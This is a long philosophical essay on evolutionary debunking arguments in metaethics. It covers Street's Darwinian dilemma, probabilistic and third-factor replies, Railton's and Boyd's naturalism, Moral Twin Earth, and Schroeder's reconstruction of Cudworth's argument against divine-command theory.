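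The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, and selection could have produced this tendency if group members were more likely to be relatives or to return favours. Many people have come to believe that being an outsider is no reason for worse treatment. If they are right, the tendency can't have spread by tracking the truth. The adaptive link account can also explain why nobody makes certain judgements, such as that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Street can point out that screaming at purple things would have done our ancestors no good, while a defender of tracking can only insist that the judgement is false.

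Realists have replied to both halves of the dilemma. Some defend tracking, while others hold that a third fact explains both why we make a judgement and why it is true. Street thinks that once tracking fails, realists are left with no relation between evolution's influence on our values and evaluative truth, and so with scepticism or an incredible coincidence. On her own constructivist view, evaluative truth depends on what people value, so there was no prior truth for evolution to steer them away from.

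### How lucky would we have to be?

Take twenty moral questions with yes-or-no answers, such as whether it is wrong to torture for fun. Assume that a value-loading process supplies answers with no connection to the moral facts, that each answer has an even chance of being right, and that getting one right makes no difference to the others. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. All twenty are right in one of these patterns, exactly nineteen in 20, and exactly eighteen in 190. The probability of at least eighteen right answers is therefore

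(190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 = 211 / 1,048,576

or about 1 in 5,000.

Someone who had the correct answers and found a score of eighteen or more would have excellent evidence that the process was connected with the truth after all. Say that she had originally put the probability of such a connection at only 1%, and that a connected process would score this well nine times out of ten. By Bayes's theorem, her confidence in a connection should rise to

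(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 211/1,048,576) ≈ 0.98

This fits the philosopher Paul Horwich's account of surprise, which Mogensen applies to Street's argument. A hundred heads in a row is astonishing both because it is extremely improbable with a fair coin and because a reasonably plausible alternative, a biased coin, would make it likely. Any particular jumbled sequence of a hundred tosses is just as improbable, but it surprises nobody because no plausible alternative would make it likely.

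In ethics, though, nobody has the correct answers on a separate sheet. Suppose people mark the process's answers by their own values, which the same process gave them. If their values haven't changed since, the score will be twenty out of twenty whether or not the process was connected with the truth, so a marker who began by giving a connection a probability of 1% should still give it 1%. Agents whom a different process had taught to give the opposite answers would also award themselves full marks. Yudkowsky's questioner similarly judges evolution's products by human values and is amazed at how well they do.

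Anyone who says both that the process had no connection with the moral facts and that at least eighteen of its twenty answers are right is therefore accepting a coincidence that had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening, if the assumptions about chance hold. The calculation can't show whether our moral beliefs are true.

### Objections to the odds

Moral questions are probably not independent. A creature with no sympathy might go wrong about torture, neglect and bullying all at once, and a creature with sympathy might get all three right. To see how much this matters, divide the twenty questions into groups whose answers are either all right or all wrong:

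| How the questions are grouped | Chance of at least 18 right answers |
|---|---|
| Twenty separate questions | 211/1,048,576 (about 1 in 5,000) |
| Ten pairs | 11/1,024 (about 1 in 93) |
| Four groups of five | 1 in 16 |
| One group of twenty | 1 in 2 |

If one principle settles all the questions, getting them all right is as likely as calling a single coin toss. This is a real weakness in any argument that multiplies small probabilities together, but it does little to help realists. In the last row, the chance of getting every question *wrong* is also 1 in 2, and the average score is ten in every row. Grouping the questions makes complete success more likely but gives no reason to expect it.

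A different objection is that basic moral truths, if there are any, are necessary. If torturing for fun is wrong, it could not have been right, so its wrongness has a probability of 1. Our moral beliefs may not be a matter of luck either. The philosopher Roger White, whom Mogensen discusses, argues that natural selection was likely to produce creatures who feel obliged to look after their offspring. Since such creatures necessarily have that obligation, evolution was likely to produce correct beliefs about it. David Copp argues more cautiously that *if* our moral beliefs are true, this is no accident.

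Mogensen reports that Street called Copp's reasoning "trivially question-begging" because it assumes that our values are roughly right. Mogensen thinks the charge fits White better than Copp, whose conclusion is conditional, but he doesn't think Copp's conclusion is enough to remove the problem. To explain why, he imagines a thousand coins, one heavily biased towards heads and the rest fair. Someone who picks a coin at random should doubt that it will land heads a hundred times in a row. But she can consistently believe that if it does, it was almost certainly the biased coin, and so was likely to land that way all along.

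The probabilities in the twenty-question example are best understood as degrees of confidence. Moral truths are necessary, but we can still ask how likely we are to have found them. The millionth digit of π is necessary too, and a person who can't look it up or calculate it should still give a guess about 1 chance in 10 of being right. But the figure of 1/2 can't be justified by physical chances, as it can for a fair coin, because no physical process settled at random whether torture is wrong.

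Mogensen argues that evolutionary facts give us no reason to expect our moral beliefs to match independent moral facts, but no reason to expect a mismatch either. Similarly, someone who doesn't know where Bermuda is can't tell that a drifting boat is off course for the island. To get from "no reason to expect success" to "success is very unlikely", the debunker has to list the possible moral truths and treat them as equally probable, which relies on the widely distrusted principle of indifference.

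But the results depend on how one describes the possibilities. Suppose we know only that a glass holds water and wine, and that the ratio of water to wine is between 1/2 and 2. If we spread our confidence evenly over that range, the probability that there is more water than wine is 2/3. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and if we spread our confidence evenly over that ratio instead, the probability is 1/3. Moral questions raise the same difficulty. If each of the twenty questions had ten possible answers instead of two, such as rating how wrong it is to break a promise from one to ten, the chance of getting at least eighteen right would fall from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 6 quadrillion. Nothing in ethics or biology determines which way of counting is correct.

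The problem gets worse if there are infinitely many possibilities. In a 2011 paper that Mogensen quotes, Street says our concepts allow that the thing most worth pursuing could be counting blades of grass or writing the number 587 over and over again. If there are infinitely many such possibilities, all equally probable, each has a probability of zero, and so does any finite number of them together. Mogensen infers that it would then be just as incredible for evolution to have got 0.1% of our moral beliefs right by luck as 99.9%. That can't be correct, since an occasional lucky hit isn't surprising.

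Mogensen concludes that the problem is an illusion. His objections do defeat any precise estimate of the odds, but Bhogal's version of the argument starts from a striking match that nothing explains, rather than from an estimate. Its weak point is the word "striking", which has to distinguish our moral beliefs from the digits of π and *e*. Bhogal leaves the notion unanalysed and thinks it may turn out to be psychological. A realist could fairly ask why what happens to strike us should count against a theory. One answer, suggested by Horwich's account, is that a match deserves suspicion when some rival theory would have led us to expect it. Mogensen himself grants that constructivism would lead us to expect coherent values to be largely correct, and that realism would not.

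### Does the argument spread to all belief?

An argument against trusting moral judgement may also be an argument against trusting anything. A debunker might demand that we show our moral judgement to be reliable without relying on any moral judgement. Nobody can do that, just as nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, or check reasoning without reasoning. If the lack of an independent check discredits ethics, it also discredits perception and logic, and with them the biology that the debunker started from. The philosopher Katia Vavova is a prominent advocate of this objection.

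A reply could draw on Street's 2006 paper. Our ancestors clearly benefited from being able to tell that a predator was rushing at them, because it might have eaten them. An explanation of why we can see large animals therefore has to mention large animals. But Street notes that some truths aren't worth detecting. Most organisms would gain nothing from sensing electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and would waste energy on the sensory equipment. She argues that a realist must therefore say what our ancestors gained by detecting moral truths, and she doubts that anyone can.

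This reply relies on perception to defend perception, since we know about predators by seeing them and their remains. A realist may argue that if biologists can assume there were predators, realists can assume that survival is good and observe that selection led us to value it. But the explanation of our ability to see predators fails if there were none, while the explanation of why people value survival works just as well if survival isn't good.

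Bhogal thinks anyone who wants to show that a match is no coincidence, including a realist, may start by supposing that the match exists and then look for an explanation. They don't have to check the match independently, which would be impossible. Perception passes his test because, once we suppose that our eyes are mostly accurate, physics and biology can explain why.

Debunkers can still overreach by asking for the wrong kind of explanation. Bhogal takes from Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke the rule that you should give up a belief if you think it neither explains nor is explained by the fact it concerns. Korman and Locke themselves reject the rule because of cases like seeing a fire in the grate and believing that smoke is coming out of the chimney. The smoke didn't cause your belief and your belief didn't cause the smoke, but the belief is reasonable because the fire accounts for both.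 The rule would also have you give up many sensible beliefs about the future. So a debunker should ask only for some good explanation of why the belief matches the fact, and allow that a common cause can sometimes provide one.

Beliefs about distant galaxies pass this more modest test, even though being right about galaxies gave our ancestors no reproductive advantage, because astronomers base those beliefs on light that reaches their telescopes. Mathematics is a harder case, since many realists about numbers think that numbers cause nothing. Bhogal notes that his argument resembles one that Hartry Field made against mathematical realism in 1989. A moral realist may take this resemblance as a sign that the argument is flawed, since mathematicians plainly know a great deal. A debunker can answer, as Street does about values, that the argument undermines only a certain theory about numbers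 and leaves arithmetic intact.

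## How realists explain a match between values and moral truth

Realists hold that no value-loading process can make cruelty wrong. At best, a process leads people to believe that cruelty is wrong, and unless they are right by luck, something must connect their belief with the fact. Realists have suggested three connections. Our ancestors may have done better because they recognised moral truths. Some further fact, such as the goodness of survival, may explain both why people hold a moral belief and why it is true. Or moral facts may be natural facts, which can cause beliefs as other natural facts do.

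### Tracking

Street thinks it is bad science to say that our ancestors gained from recognising moral truths, and most philosophers who discuss the question agree with her. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that their objections fail.

One objection is that Street's own account is simpler because it leaves out moral facts. Artiga replies that Street's dilemma grants realism for the sake of argument, so a critic who uses it can't then object to counting moral facts. He is right about the number of things each side believes in, but an explanation can also be too complicated because it includes something that plays no part in producing the result. Physicists believe in neutrinos, for example, but someone who used neutrinos to explain why bread rises would still have to show that they help it rise.

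Another objection is that moral facts have no effects. If so, an ancestor who could detect the wrongness of burning down a wood was no better off than one who only thought he could. Artiga answers that realists had this problem before anyone brought up evolution, and several have tried to solve it. Naturalists think moral facts are natural facts, and natural facts have effects. Even some non-naturalists, such as Russ Shafer-Landau, hold that moral properties inherit the effects of the non-moral properties that make them up. Realists who believe that moral facts cause nothing can't use this defence.

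Artiga thinks the strongest objection is that Street's adaptive link account explains more. His reply borrows from teleosemantics, a family of theories about how a state of an animal comes to represent something. Cockroaches have two short appendages at the rear, with fine hairs that sense moving air. When the air moves at a certain speed, which often enough means that a predator is close, a nerve cell fires and the cockroach runs the other way. To explain why cockroaches have this system, a biologist needs to say both that the cell fired often enough when there was a predator and that the insect ran when it fired. A cell that detected predators without moving the legs would have been useless. Street asks how merely representing a moral truth could have helped anybody, but no sense organ helps an animal merely by representing something, so the explanation has to include both accurate representation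 and the useful behaviour it led to.

He adds a second model, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, in which truth plays no part in the selection. An inner state happens to occur when a certain condition holds, and it also happens to trigger a useful movement. Selection preserves this arrangement, and the state comes to represent the condition only after that. On this model, people's moral beliefs could track the truth today even though none of their ancestors survived by believing anything true.

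Street's rival account also has gaps, according to *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a seminar on metaphysical grounding. Selection could have got parents to feed their children through an urge alone, so it is unclear why people also ended up judging that they should. Many moral judgements also don't motivate action. For example, someone who thinks she is permitted but not required to lend her car may feel no urge to lend it or to refuse.

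Artiga claims only to have refuted the usual arguments that our moral beliefs don't track moral facts, not to have shown that they do. To show that, he would have to address an important difference between a cockroach and a parent. Running helps a cockroach survive when there is a predator and wastes energy when there isn't, which is a good reason to say that the nerve cell represents predators. Feeding a child increases a parent's evolutionary fitness when the child is hungry and carries the parent's genes, so by the same standard the parent's judgement would represent hunger or kinship. Whether it also represents a duty depends on whether the duty consists in facts of that kind. Tracking therefore requires more than natural selection producing useful judgements. In some circumstances, a judgement must have increased fitness *because* it was correct, and would have reduced fitness if it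 had been false.

Players in the cake-division model make the same demand whatever happens, so they aren't responding to fairness or anything else. Asking for half is advantageous in the fair population but not in the mixed one, yet few people think that an equal split is fair only among those who already practise it. A realist can say that the fair population reached the right answer, but can't use its rightness to explain why the population reached it.

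### Something that explains both

Street argued that realists who see any helpful connection between selection and moral truth must accept the tracking account. *Applications in Metaethics* traces this argument to an ambiguity in "tracking", which may mean only that selection pushed our judgements towards the truth, or also that it did so because true judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce. Realists can accept the first claim and reject the second if they can find a third factor that made a judgement useful and also makes it true. Robert Nozick had suggested this in 1981. Ethical behaviour, such as helping one's children to escape predators, favours reproduction "through the very aspects that make it ethical".

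Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, calls his version a pre-established harmony. The phrase comes from Leibniz, who compared mind and body to two clocks that never touch but always agree because their maker set them to the same time. Enoch does without the maker. Survival, he suggests, is at least somewhat good, and selection favours creatures who value it. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, work through this kind of explanation for a single belief:

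1. Survival is good, at least to some extent, so whatever promotes survival is good to that extent.
2. Feeding children keeps them alive, so feeding them is good. This could not easily have been otherwise.
3. Believing that it is good moves parents to do it, so selection favours the belief. This could not easily have been otherwise either.
4. So people believe that feeding their children is good, they are right, and they could not easily have been wrong.

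Even a non-naturalist can accept this whole explanation, because no moral fact causes a belief at any stage of it. The explanation is much weaker on questions about whose survival matters. A man who steals his neighbour's grain in a famine helps his own children survive, but what he owes the neighbour's children doesn't follow from the premise that survival is somewhat good.

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune asks what would follow if pleasure were usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad, and what would follow if this were false. He doesn't assert that the first is true.

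Suppose pleasure is usually good. Our ancestors came to take pleasure in nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and standing within the group, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them harder and left more descendants. People then judged these things good, and most of those judgements are correct because the things are pleasant. On this view, selection made food pleasant, which both gave food its value and led people to value it, rather than helping them detect a value it already had. Skarsaune treats the goodness of pleasure itself as a fact independent of selection.

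If the claim is false, we are usually wrong to think that we have more reason to eat food we like than food we dislike, or that root-canal surgery is better with an anaesthetic than without. A great many of our evaluative beliefs are then false, as Street's argument implies. Skarsaune thinks a realist can accept this without worry, because anyone should agree that *if* pain isn't usually bad, we are badly wrong about value.

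Street anticipated that realists would appeal to pain. She argued that a sensation isn't a pain unless the creature feels moved to avoid it, so pain's badness depends on attitudes. Skarsaune replies that she conflates disliking a sensation, wanting it to stop and judging it bad. An animal with no concepts can dislike being burned but can't judge it bad. Realists such as Parfit agree that pain involves dislike, and deny only that its badness depends on anyone's judgement. This seems right, and it fits the distinction between a moral principle and the cases it applies to, since a creature's dislike helps make its sensation a case of pain but doesn't make it true that pain is bad.

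Many of the tendencies that natural selection left us with have no obvious tie to pleasure, such as repaying favours and injuries, admiring altruists and putting one's own group first. Skarsaune thinks these have a weaker hold on us. Christian ethics rejects repaying ill with ill, Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruists, and most people Skarsaune knows reject the idea that outsiders count for less, whereas hardly anyone can help thinking that it is bad to starve. But his explanation is strongest for judgements about what is good for oneself, and a large part of morality concerns what people owe to friends, enemies and strangers. As he points out, the claim that pain is bad for the sufferer is distinct from the claim that other people have a reason to prevent it. If a manager enjoys humiliating a junior colleague, her pleasure is probably good for her, and nothing in the explanation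 shows that she should stop.

Erik Wielenberg's version concerns what people owe one another. Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* explains that his third factor is a set of mental faculties, such as reason, that evolved because they were useful. Philosophers widely agree that if there are any rights, creatures with these faculties have them. The same faculties enable a creature to believe that it has rights, so if rights exist, any creature able to form this belief will be correct. But slaveholders also used these faculties when they concluded that their slaves had no rights. Wielenberg can say that the slaveholders were mistaken, but his third factor doesn't explain why people should tend to be right about other people's rights.

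Realists can explain different moral beliefs in different ways, as *Applications in Metaethics* recommends. Natural selection may have led us away from the truth in some cases, perhaps by making incest seem wrong in itself, and towards it in others, such as the judgement that pain is something to avoid. Further judgements may come from a general ability to reason, which selection favoured for other purposes. This approach is sensible, but we already need some moral views to decide which explanation fits which belief.

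If whatever helps a person survive is somewhat good, then greed in the mixed cake population has as much to recommend it as modesty and more than fairness, which seems wrong. Nozick's idea works better when players tend to meet others who make the same demand. Asking for half succeeds in that case because half is the largest share that both players can demand at once. This is plausibly also part of what makes asking for half fair. If so, the same feature explains why the demand spread and why it is right, but a realist must already believe that this feature matters morally.

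### Do these explanations assume what they have to prove?

Enoch, Skarsaune and Wielenberg all rely on at least one moral or evaluative premise, even if only conditionally. Street asks how a realist came to believe that premise. If selection also influenced a belief such as "survival is good", she can pose her dilemma again about that belief. She also objects, as she did to Copp, that such a defence restates the match without explaining it.

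Street accepts that a defence of eyesight also relies on eyesight, but thinks some circular defences are better than others. A man who looks around, counts six chairs and declares that he must be good at seeing chairs has learned nothing about his eyesight. An explanation of how seeing solid objects, such as predators, kept our ancestors alive is more helpful. Street thinks third-factor explanations are like counting the chairs. *Applications in Metaethics* contains two replies. One is that third-factor explanations, like the evolutionary explanation of eyesight, combine several claims to show how a faculty came to be reliable. The other is that even the evolutionary explanation doesn't help. Suppose readers find a book of unknown origin about an unrecorded period of history. If the book says halfway through that people carefully checked all books of this sort and destroyed the unreliable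 ones, that gives readers no reason to trust it.

This example treats moral judgement and eyesight alike, but it leaves both poorly supported. If the story can't support the book, the belief that survival is good can't support our moral judgement. The handout concedes that there may be no satisfactory general defence of our basic faculties, and claims only that ethics is no worse off than anything else.

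Korman and Locke also reject the charge that defenders of a third factor beg the question. These defenders use premises that their opponents dispute, trust a faculty without independent evidence for it, and argue from beliefs to the reliability of those beliefs. But banning any of these practices would rule out almost all beliefs. If people couldn't use disputed premises, for instance, a sceptic could deprive them of all their premises just by disputing them.

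Korman and Locke think people may trust their moral judgement until they have a reason not to. But many realists have supplied such a reason by admitting that moral facts neither explain their moral beliefs nor result from them. In Korman and Locke's example, Jack looks into a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He believes that a proton made the streak he sees, because Martians told him that protons make such streaks. Then he learns that the Martians had done no physics and chose the word "proton" because they liked its sound. A law of Martian psychology makes them like it, so they could not easily have told him anything else. Protons make those streaks as a matter of natural law, so Jack could not easily have been wrong, and he can work this out from what he already believes. He should still give up his belief about the streak, because it is unconnected to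 what protons do.

A third factor doesn't solve Jack's problem. Suppose he learns in the normal way that somebody has just fired a proton through the chamber, and concludes without looking that there is a streak. The proton explains both the streak and, in part, his belief in it. But he inferred the streak from the proton by relying on what the Martians told him, so he should give up this belief as well. Similarly, a realist who knows that food keeps children alive needs the belief that survival is good to conclude that feeding them is good. If no facts about goodness help to explain why she believes survival is good, she seems to be in Jack's position.

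The argument applies even where there is no independent expert to ask, as in morality. Jack could ask a physicist, but in another of their cases, a woman called Neora has nobody to ask. She has a clear intuition that an all-powerful god exists. She then learns that she lives in a computer simulation, and that its designers could only create conscious inhabitants by giving them a strong disposition to believe in such a god. As she sees it, she could not easily have lacked the belief, and nothing could easily have prevented an all-powerful being from existing. It would still be unreasonable for her to remain convinced.

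Korman and Locke reject the stricter rule because of the smoking chimney, and they derive a looser one from such cases. The looser rule requires you to suspend a belief only if you think that no facts about its subject explain it or result from it. Beliefs about solid objects pass, which gives Street the contrast with eyesight that she wanted. But the rule depends on what counts as a belief's subject. If the belief that the sun will set in the west is partly about the future, the rule might absurdly forbid it. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* distinguishes two readings of the rule, rejects one as implausible, and argues that non-naturalists can answer the criticism based on the other. There may well be a better rule, but it will have to give the right answer about Jack.

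If Korman and Locke are right, realists need moral facts that help explain moral beliefs. A theist might say that God knows the moral facts and arranged for evolution to produce people who would know them too. A rationalist might say that we grasp moral truths through reason much as we detect objects with our eyes, but nobody has a good account of how a fact without effects could affect anyone's reasoning. T. M. Scanlon's realism does not rely on tracking, but according to *Reason monolithism* (2023), it assumes that the faculty of reason could have taken only one form, which is scientifically implausible. Naturalists can offer a more familiar kind of explanation.

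### Moral facts as natural causes

A wall's dampness helps explain why people think it is damp. If injustice is a natural property of societies, it might similarly help explain why people think their society is unjust.

Peter Railton developed this idea in his article *Moral Realism* (1986). He begins with Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew everything about his body and situation would want him to drink clear fluids instead. Railton identifies Lonnie's real interest in clear fluids with the facts about Lonnie that would lead this better-informed version to want them for him. These are ordinary physical facts, and they hold whether or not Lonnie knows them. They can also change what he wants. If he happens to drink some lemonade, he will feel better and may want it next time.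 Over many such episodes, people's desires tend to move towards their interests, even if they never work out why.

Railton explains moral rightness in a similar way, but for a whole society. Roughly, an arrangement is right if fully informed people who counted everyone's interests equally would approve of it. An arrangement that neglects some people's interests leaves them discontented, and they may work badly, leave or rebel. The society may respond with force, but it may also change its rules, and people may come to think the old ones were wrong. In that case, the neglect caused the unrest, which led to the new moral belief. For Railton, the neglect also made the old rules wrong. A moral fact has then helped to produce knowledge of itself, which is what Korman and Locke say a realist needs.

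However, unmet interests affect a society only if somebody can make trouble over them. Babies, animals and people not yet born can't rebel, and a small minority may be too weak to try. Railton doesn't claim that discontent always leads to justice, and whether it does depends on who has power. If moral beliefs respond to the interests of those who can protest, we should expect gaps in people's moral knowledge where the victims couldn't.

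The cake game shows both the strength and the weakness of this account. In the mixed population, everyone gets less on average than under equal division, so everyone has an unmet interest, but nobody gains by asking for half on her own. If a third of the population, drawn equally from both types, agreed to ask for half together, there would be equal numbers of modest, fair and greedy players, and the population would then move to equal division. The players in the model can't make such an agreement, but people who talk to each other could. On Railton's account, then, the unfair outcome gives people a motive to change it, but that motive comes from the wasted cake. If one caste always took two-thirds and another always accepted a third, no cake would be wasted. Only the lower caste would then have a complaint, and whether the complaint changed anything would depend on that caste's power.

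Some realists say that a view like Railton's isn't about morality at all. Thomas Nagel wrote that if values are objective, "they have to be objective values, not objective anything else". *Realism and Reduction* (Schroeder 2005) examines this reaction using an evangelical comic strip, in which a student argues that only God could hold the nuclei of atoms together. Physicists already believe that the strong nuclear force does this. If someone said she believed in God and that God *was* the strong nuclear force, we would call her an atheist. The force didn't create the universe and doesn't love anybody, so her theory makes too many central claims about God false.

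Schroeder thinks theories that identify moral properties with natural ones have better prospects than a theory that identifies God with the strong nuclear force. Many central claims about God involve ordinary notions such as creating and knowing, so a theorist who adjusts them to fit the strong nuclear force will soon be saying false things about creation and knowledge too. Many central claims in ethics link one normative notion with another. For example, many philosophers hold that a person who judges that she ought to do something will feel moved to do it if she is rational, and someone who gives a naturalist account of "ought" can give a matching account of "rational". But many other central claims concern particular acts. If what is right depends only on everyone's interests, it could be right to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. Korman and Locke, in *Evolutionary Debunking and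 Moral Relativism*, say that naturalist theories of this kind tend to have "profoundly counterintuitive" moral implications. Railton could accept some of these as discoveries, but if there were too many, he would be in the same position as someone who identifies God with the strong nuclear force.

### Moral Twin Earth

Naturalists must also explain why the word "right" refers to one natural property rather than another. Richard Boyd offered an answer in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). People who knew no chemistry were still talking about H2O when they talked about water, because H2O was what they drank and washed in, and contact with it gradually corrected what they said. Boyd generalises this to say, roughly, that a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. The property then causally regulates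 the use of the word. He thinks the use of "good" is regulated by a cluster of things that meet human needs and tend to support one another, such as health, friendship and control over one's life.

On this theory, a value-loading process has a larger role than realists usually give it. It helps determine which property people are talking about when they call something good, though it doesn't make anything good.

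Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued against Boyd in the early 1990s by imagining Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours whose inhabitants also use "good" and "right" to judge actions and decide what to do. They supposed that the properties that regulate these words on Earth concern the consequences of actions, while different properties regulate them on Twin Earth, and the best theory of those properties puts duties ahead of consequences. The words are regulated differently because Twin Earthlings feel guilt more readily than we do and sympathy less readily. Both patterns of use are stable. If Boyd's account is correct, "right" means different things on the two planets, so an Earthling who says that it is right to break a promise to save a life and a Twin Earthling who says that it isn't could both be speaking the truth.

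This verdict would be correct for water. If the clear liquid in another planet's lakes had a different chemical structure, travellers from Earth would conclude that the planet's inhabitants meant something else by "water", and there would be nothing to argue about. But the two people discussing the promise seem to disagree, and they could go on arguing after learning exactly what regulates each other's words. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't work as Boyd says.

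The two cake populations could face the same problem. Suppose each acquired a word for the proper way to divide things. In one population, equal division regulates the use of the word. In the other, people apply it to the custom in which modest people ask for a third and greedy people ask for two-thirds. By Boyd's test, both populations might speak truly when they call their own custom "proper". A visitor from the fair population who protested that the greedy take too much would not be disagreeing with the locals, because they would mean different things by the word.

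Some naturalists reply that causal regulation isn't the only thing that fixes what a word means. Before modern chemistry, people no doubt called some lumps of pyrite "gold", but the word didn't mean "gold or pyrite", because gold is a real kind of thing and "gold or pyrite" is an arbitrary collection. In philosophers' terms, some properties are more natural than others, and so more eligible to be what a word means. Mark van Roojen used this idea in 2006 to answer Horgan and Timmons. If one moral property is much more eligible than its rivals, the word "right" could refer to it on both planets. The two peoples would then really disagree, and at least one would be wrong, however stable its habits were. In the cake populations, simplicity alone may not make equal division the more eligible property, because "everything to the tallest" is simple too.

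Recent work has moved the argument away from meaning. Street had argued that if another community's moral words could be regulated by a different natural property from ours, no standard independent of people's attitudes would show whose use was better. Timothy Williamson replies in *Good as Usual* (2025) that both communities could still be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that one community's property might be more natural than the other's. Clarke-Doane agrees in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), and notes that Boyd said in 1988 that each community's subject matter would be independent of its beliefs. Clarke-Doane thinks this kind of realism is easy to defend but doesn't settle what to do.

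To show this, he supposes that we ought to kill one person to save five, but that we ought-twin not to, where "ought-twin" is the corresponding word on Twin Earth. A visitor who knows all the facts about the properties these two words refer to still has to decide whether to kill. She may learn that her word "ought" refers to the first property, but that is a fact about her language, and it would be odd to let it settle whether to kill someone.

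Clarke-Doane argues that eligibility doesn't help her either. In an example he takes from Matti Eklund, two communities use the word "tasty" for different foods. One community happens to like whatever contains a certain chemical element, so its word refers to the more natural property, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste. If naturalness is purely descriptive, the visitor can ask why it should guide her. If it is normative, a twin version of it will favour the other property, and she has to choose again.

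A realist may answer that someone who knows what she ought to do, all things considered, has no further question to ask. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" a question is a factual relation, then settling has a twin version too. If calling the question settled instead expresses a commitment, then the commitment settled it, not the visitor's knowledge. Expressivists have always said something close to this, but it doesn't show that moral facts don't exist, and Clarke-Doane accepts that they do in Williamson's sense. His argument also applies to constructivists who think that moral judgements state facts. The visitor could learn exactly how each planet's history led its people to the facts their words describe and still have to decide whether to kill.

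## Whether creating an obligation requires a prior obligation

Suppose someone tells Clarke-Doane's visitor to Moral Twin Earth that evolution and her upbringing led her to judge that she shouldn't kill. She could reasonably ask why she should follow that judgement. If she has a duty to follow it, evolution and upbringing can't have created that duty, because they could bind her only if she already had it. If she has no such duty, she may ignore the judgement.

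Philosophers first used this argument against the view that God's commands create every obligation. It goes back to Ralph Cudworth, a seventeenth-century Cambridge philosopher. In *A Treatise concerning Eternal and Immutable Morality*, published posthumously in 1731, he attacked thinkers who held that nothing was good or evil by nature and that good and evil were "Positive, Arbitrary and Factitious only". Some of them thought God had laid down morality, while others, such as Thomas Hobbes, thought the sovereign had.

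### A command to obey commands

Schroeder (2005), in *Cudworth and Normative Explanations*, reconstructs the argument, starting with theological voluntarism, the view that whenever a person ought to do something, it is because God has commanded her to do it. If Schroeder commands somebody to bring him his slippers, his command does not give that person a duty to fetch them. God's commands must therefore have an authority that Schroeder's lack. A natural view is that this authority consists in the fact that people ought to do what God commands.

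If asked why people ought to obey God, a voluntarist can only answer that God has commanded them to. But that command would bind only people who were already obliged to obey him, and they wouldn't need it. So at least one obligation, the obligation to obey, doesn't come from a command.

Cudworth's objection applies to the claim that people ought to do things *because* God commands them. It doesn't affect the weaker claim that people ought to do exactly what God commands, since God might well command obedience too. But that command couldn't be what makes obedience a duty.

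Nothing in this reasoning is special to God. It seems to work against any theory of the following form:

*Whenever a person ought to do A, that is because she stands in relation R to A.*

R could be the relation she stands in to whatever God commands her to do, to whatever would serve her interests, or to whatever would do the most good. Most relations create no obligations. One of Schroeder's examples is being exactly thirty miles south of a piece of paper with the action written on it in Sanskrit. So R must be special, and if it is special because people ought to do whatever they stand in R to, the theory can't explain *that* obligation. Cudworth's argument would then refute every theory that gives one general explanation of what people ought to do. Many philosophers who think the argument is fatal to voluntarism are much less worried about utilitarianism, which suggests that the argument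 relies on a hidden assumption.

### Two readings

Schroeder finds an ambiguity in "you ought to do what God commands". On the conditional reading, if God has commanded you to do something, you ought to do it. On the categorical reading, you already ought to obey God.

The conditional reading could be true even if nobody had any obligations. Similarly, a club may have a rule that members pay for whatever they break, but nobody owes anything until a member breaks something. This reading is also all that a voluntarist needs to distinguish God from a man who wants his slippers. Her theory is about why people have the obligations they have, and the conditional doesn't imply that they have any. She therefore doesn't have to explain the conditional by a command, so her account isn't circular.

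Cudworth needs the categorical reading. He writes of an "antecedent obligation to obedience", which is an obligation like any other and so falls within the voluntarist's theory. But that obligation doesn't follow from the conditional. Unless he can show that the conditional could be true only because the categorical claim is true, his argument moves from one reading to the other without justification.

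### The Standard Model

Some conditionals do depend on categorical facts in this way. If you can drive from Philadelphia to Destruction Bay, you can drive from Philadelphia to Anchorage, but only because there is a road from Destruction Bay to Anchorage. Schroeder gives a similar example involving obligation. Rachel's poetry professor has told her to spend an hour every morning writing about what she is thinking about. On Monday she wakes up thinking about feather pillows, so she ought to write about feather pillows. Every morning, if she is thinking about something, she ought to write about it, because the assignment gave her a standing obligation and her thoughts determine what she has to do to fulfil it.

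Schroeder calls this pattern the Standard Model. An explanation of the form "X ought to do A because P" follows it when:

1. there is some further action B that X ought to do;
2. X ought to do B, and not just because P;
3. P explains why doing A is a way of doing B.

In Rachel's case on Thursday, A is writing about Phil's smile, P is the fact that she is thinking about it, and B is writing about whatever she is thinking about.

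Cudworth and his eighteenth-century follower Richard Price thought promises worked like this too. Suppose one person promises to be at a diner at noon and another promises to be at a chili restaurant. According to Price, neither creates a new duty, even though they seem to create two different ones out of nothing. Both already had a duty to keep their promises, and each promise only made going to a particular restaurant a way of fulfilling that duty.

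Cudworth is right if every explanation of an obligation has to follow the Standard Model. The voluntarist would then have to cite a further obligation that no command had created, and her theory rules out such obligations.

Schroeder thinks many philosophers accept this requirement without noticing, because so many explanations do follow the Standard Model. But suppose John ought to ski because he likes skiing, and Jim ought to help his sister Mary study for her law-school entrance test because she is his sister. On the Standard Model, any explanation of this difference must appeal to something both men ought to do, and ultimately to something everybody ought to do. Yet many people find John's and Jim's cases easier to understand than a duty that binds everyone regardless of what they are like. They may be wrong, but the Standard Model would make their position incoherent, which is hard to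 believe.

### Milwaukee and Chicago

Schroeder's counterexample comes from geography. Marcus is north of Chicago because he is in Milwaukee, and anyone who goes to Milwaukee will be north of Chicago. To explain this in the same way as Rachel's case, we would have to find a place that Marcus was already north of before he went. There need not be one, because even at the South Pole, where he wouldn't be north of anything, it would be true that if he went to Milwaukee, he would be north of Chicago.

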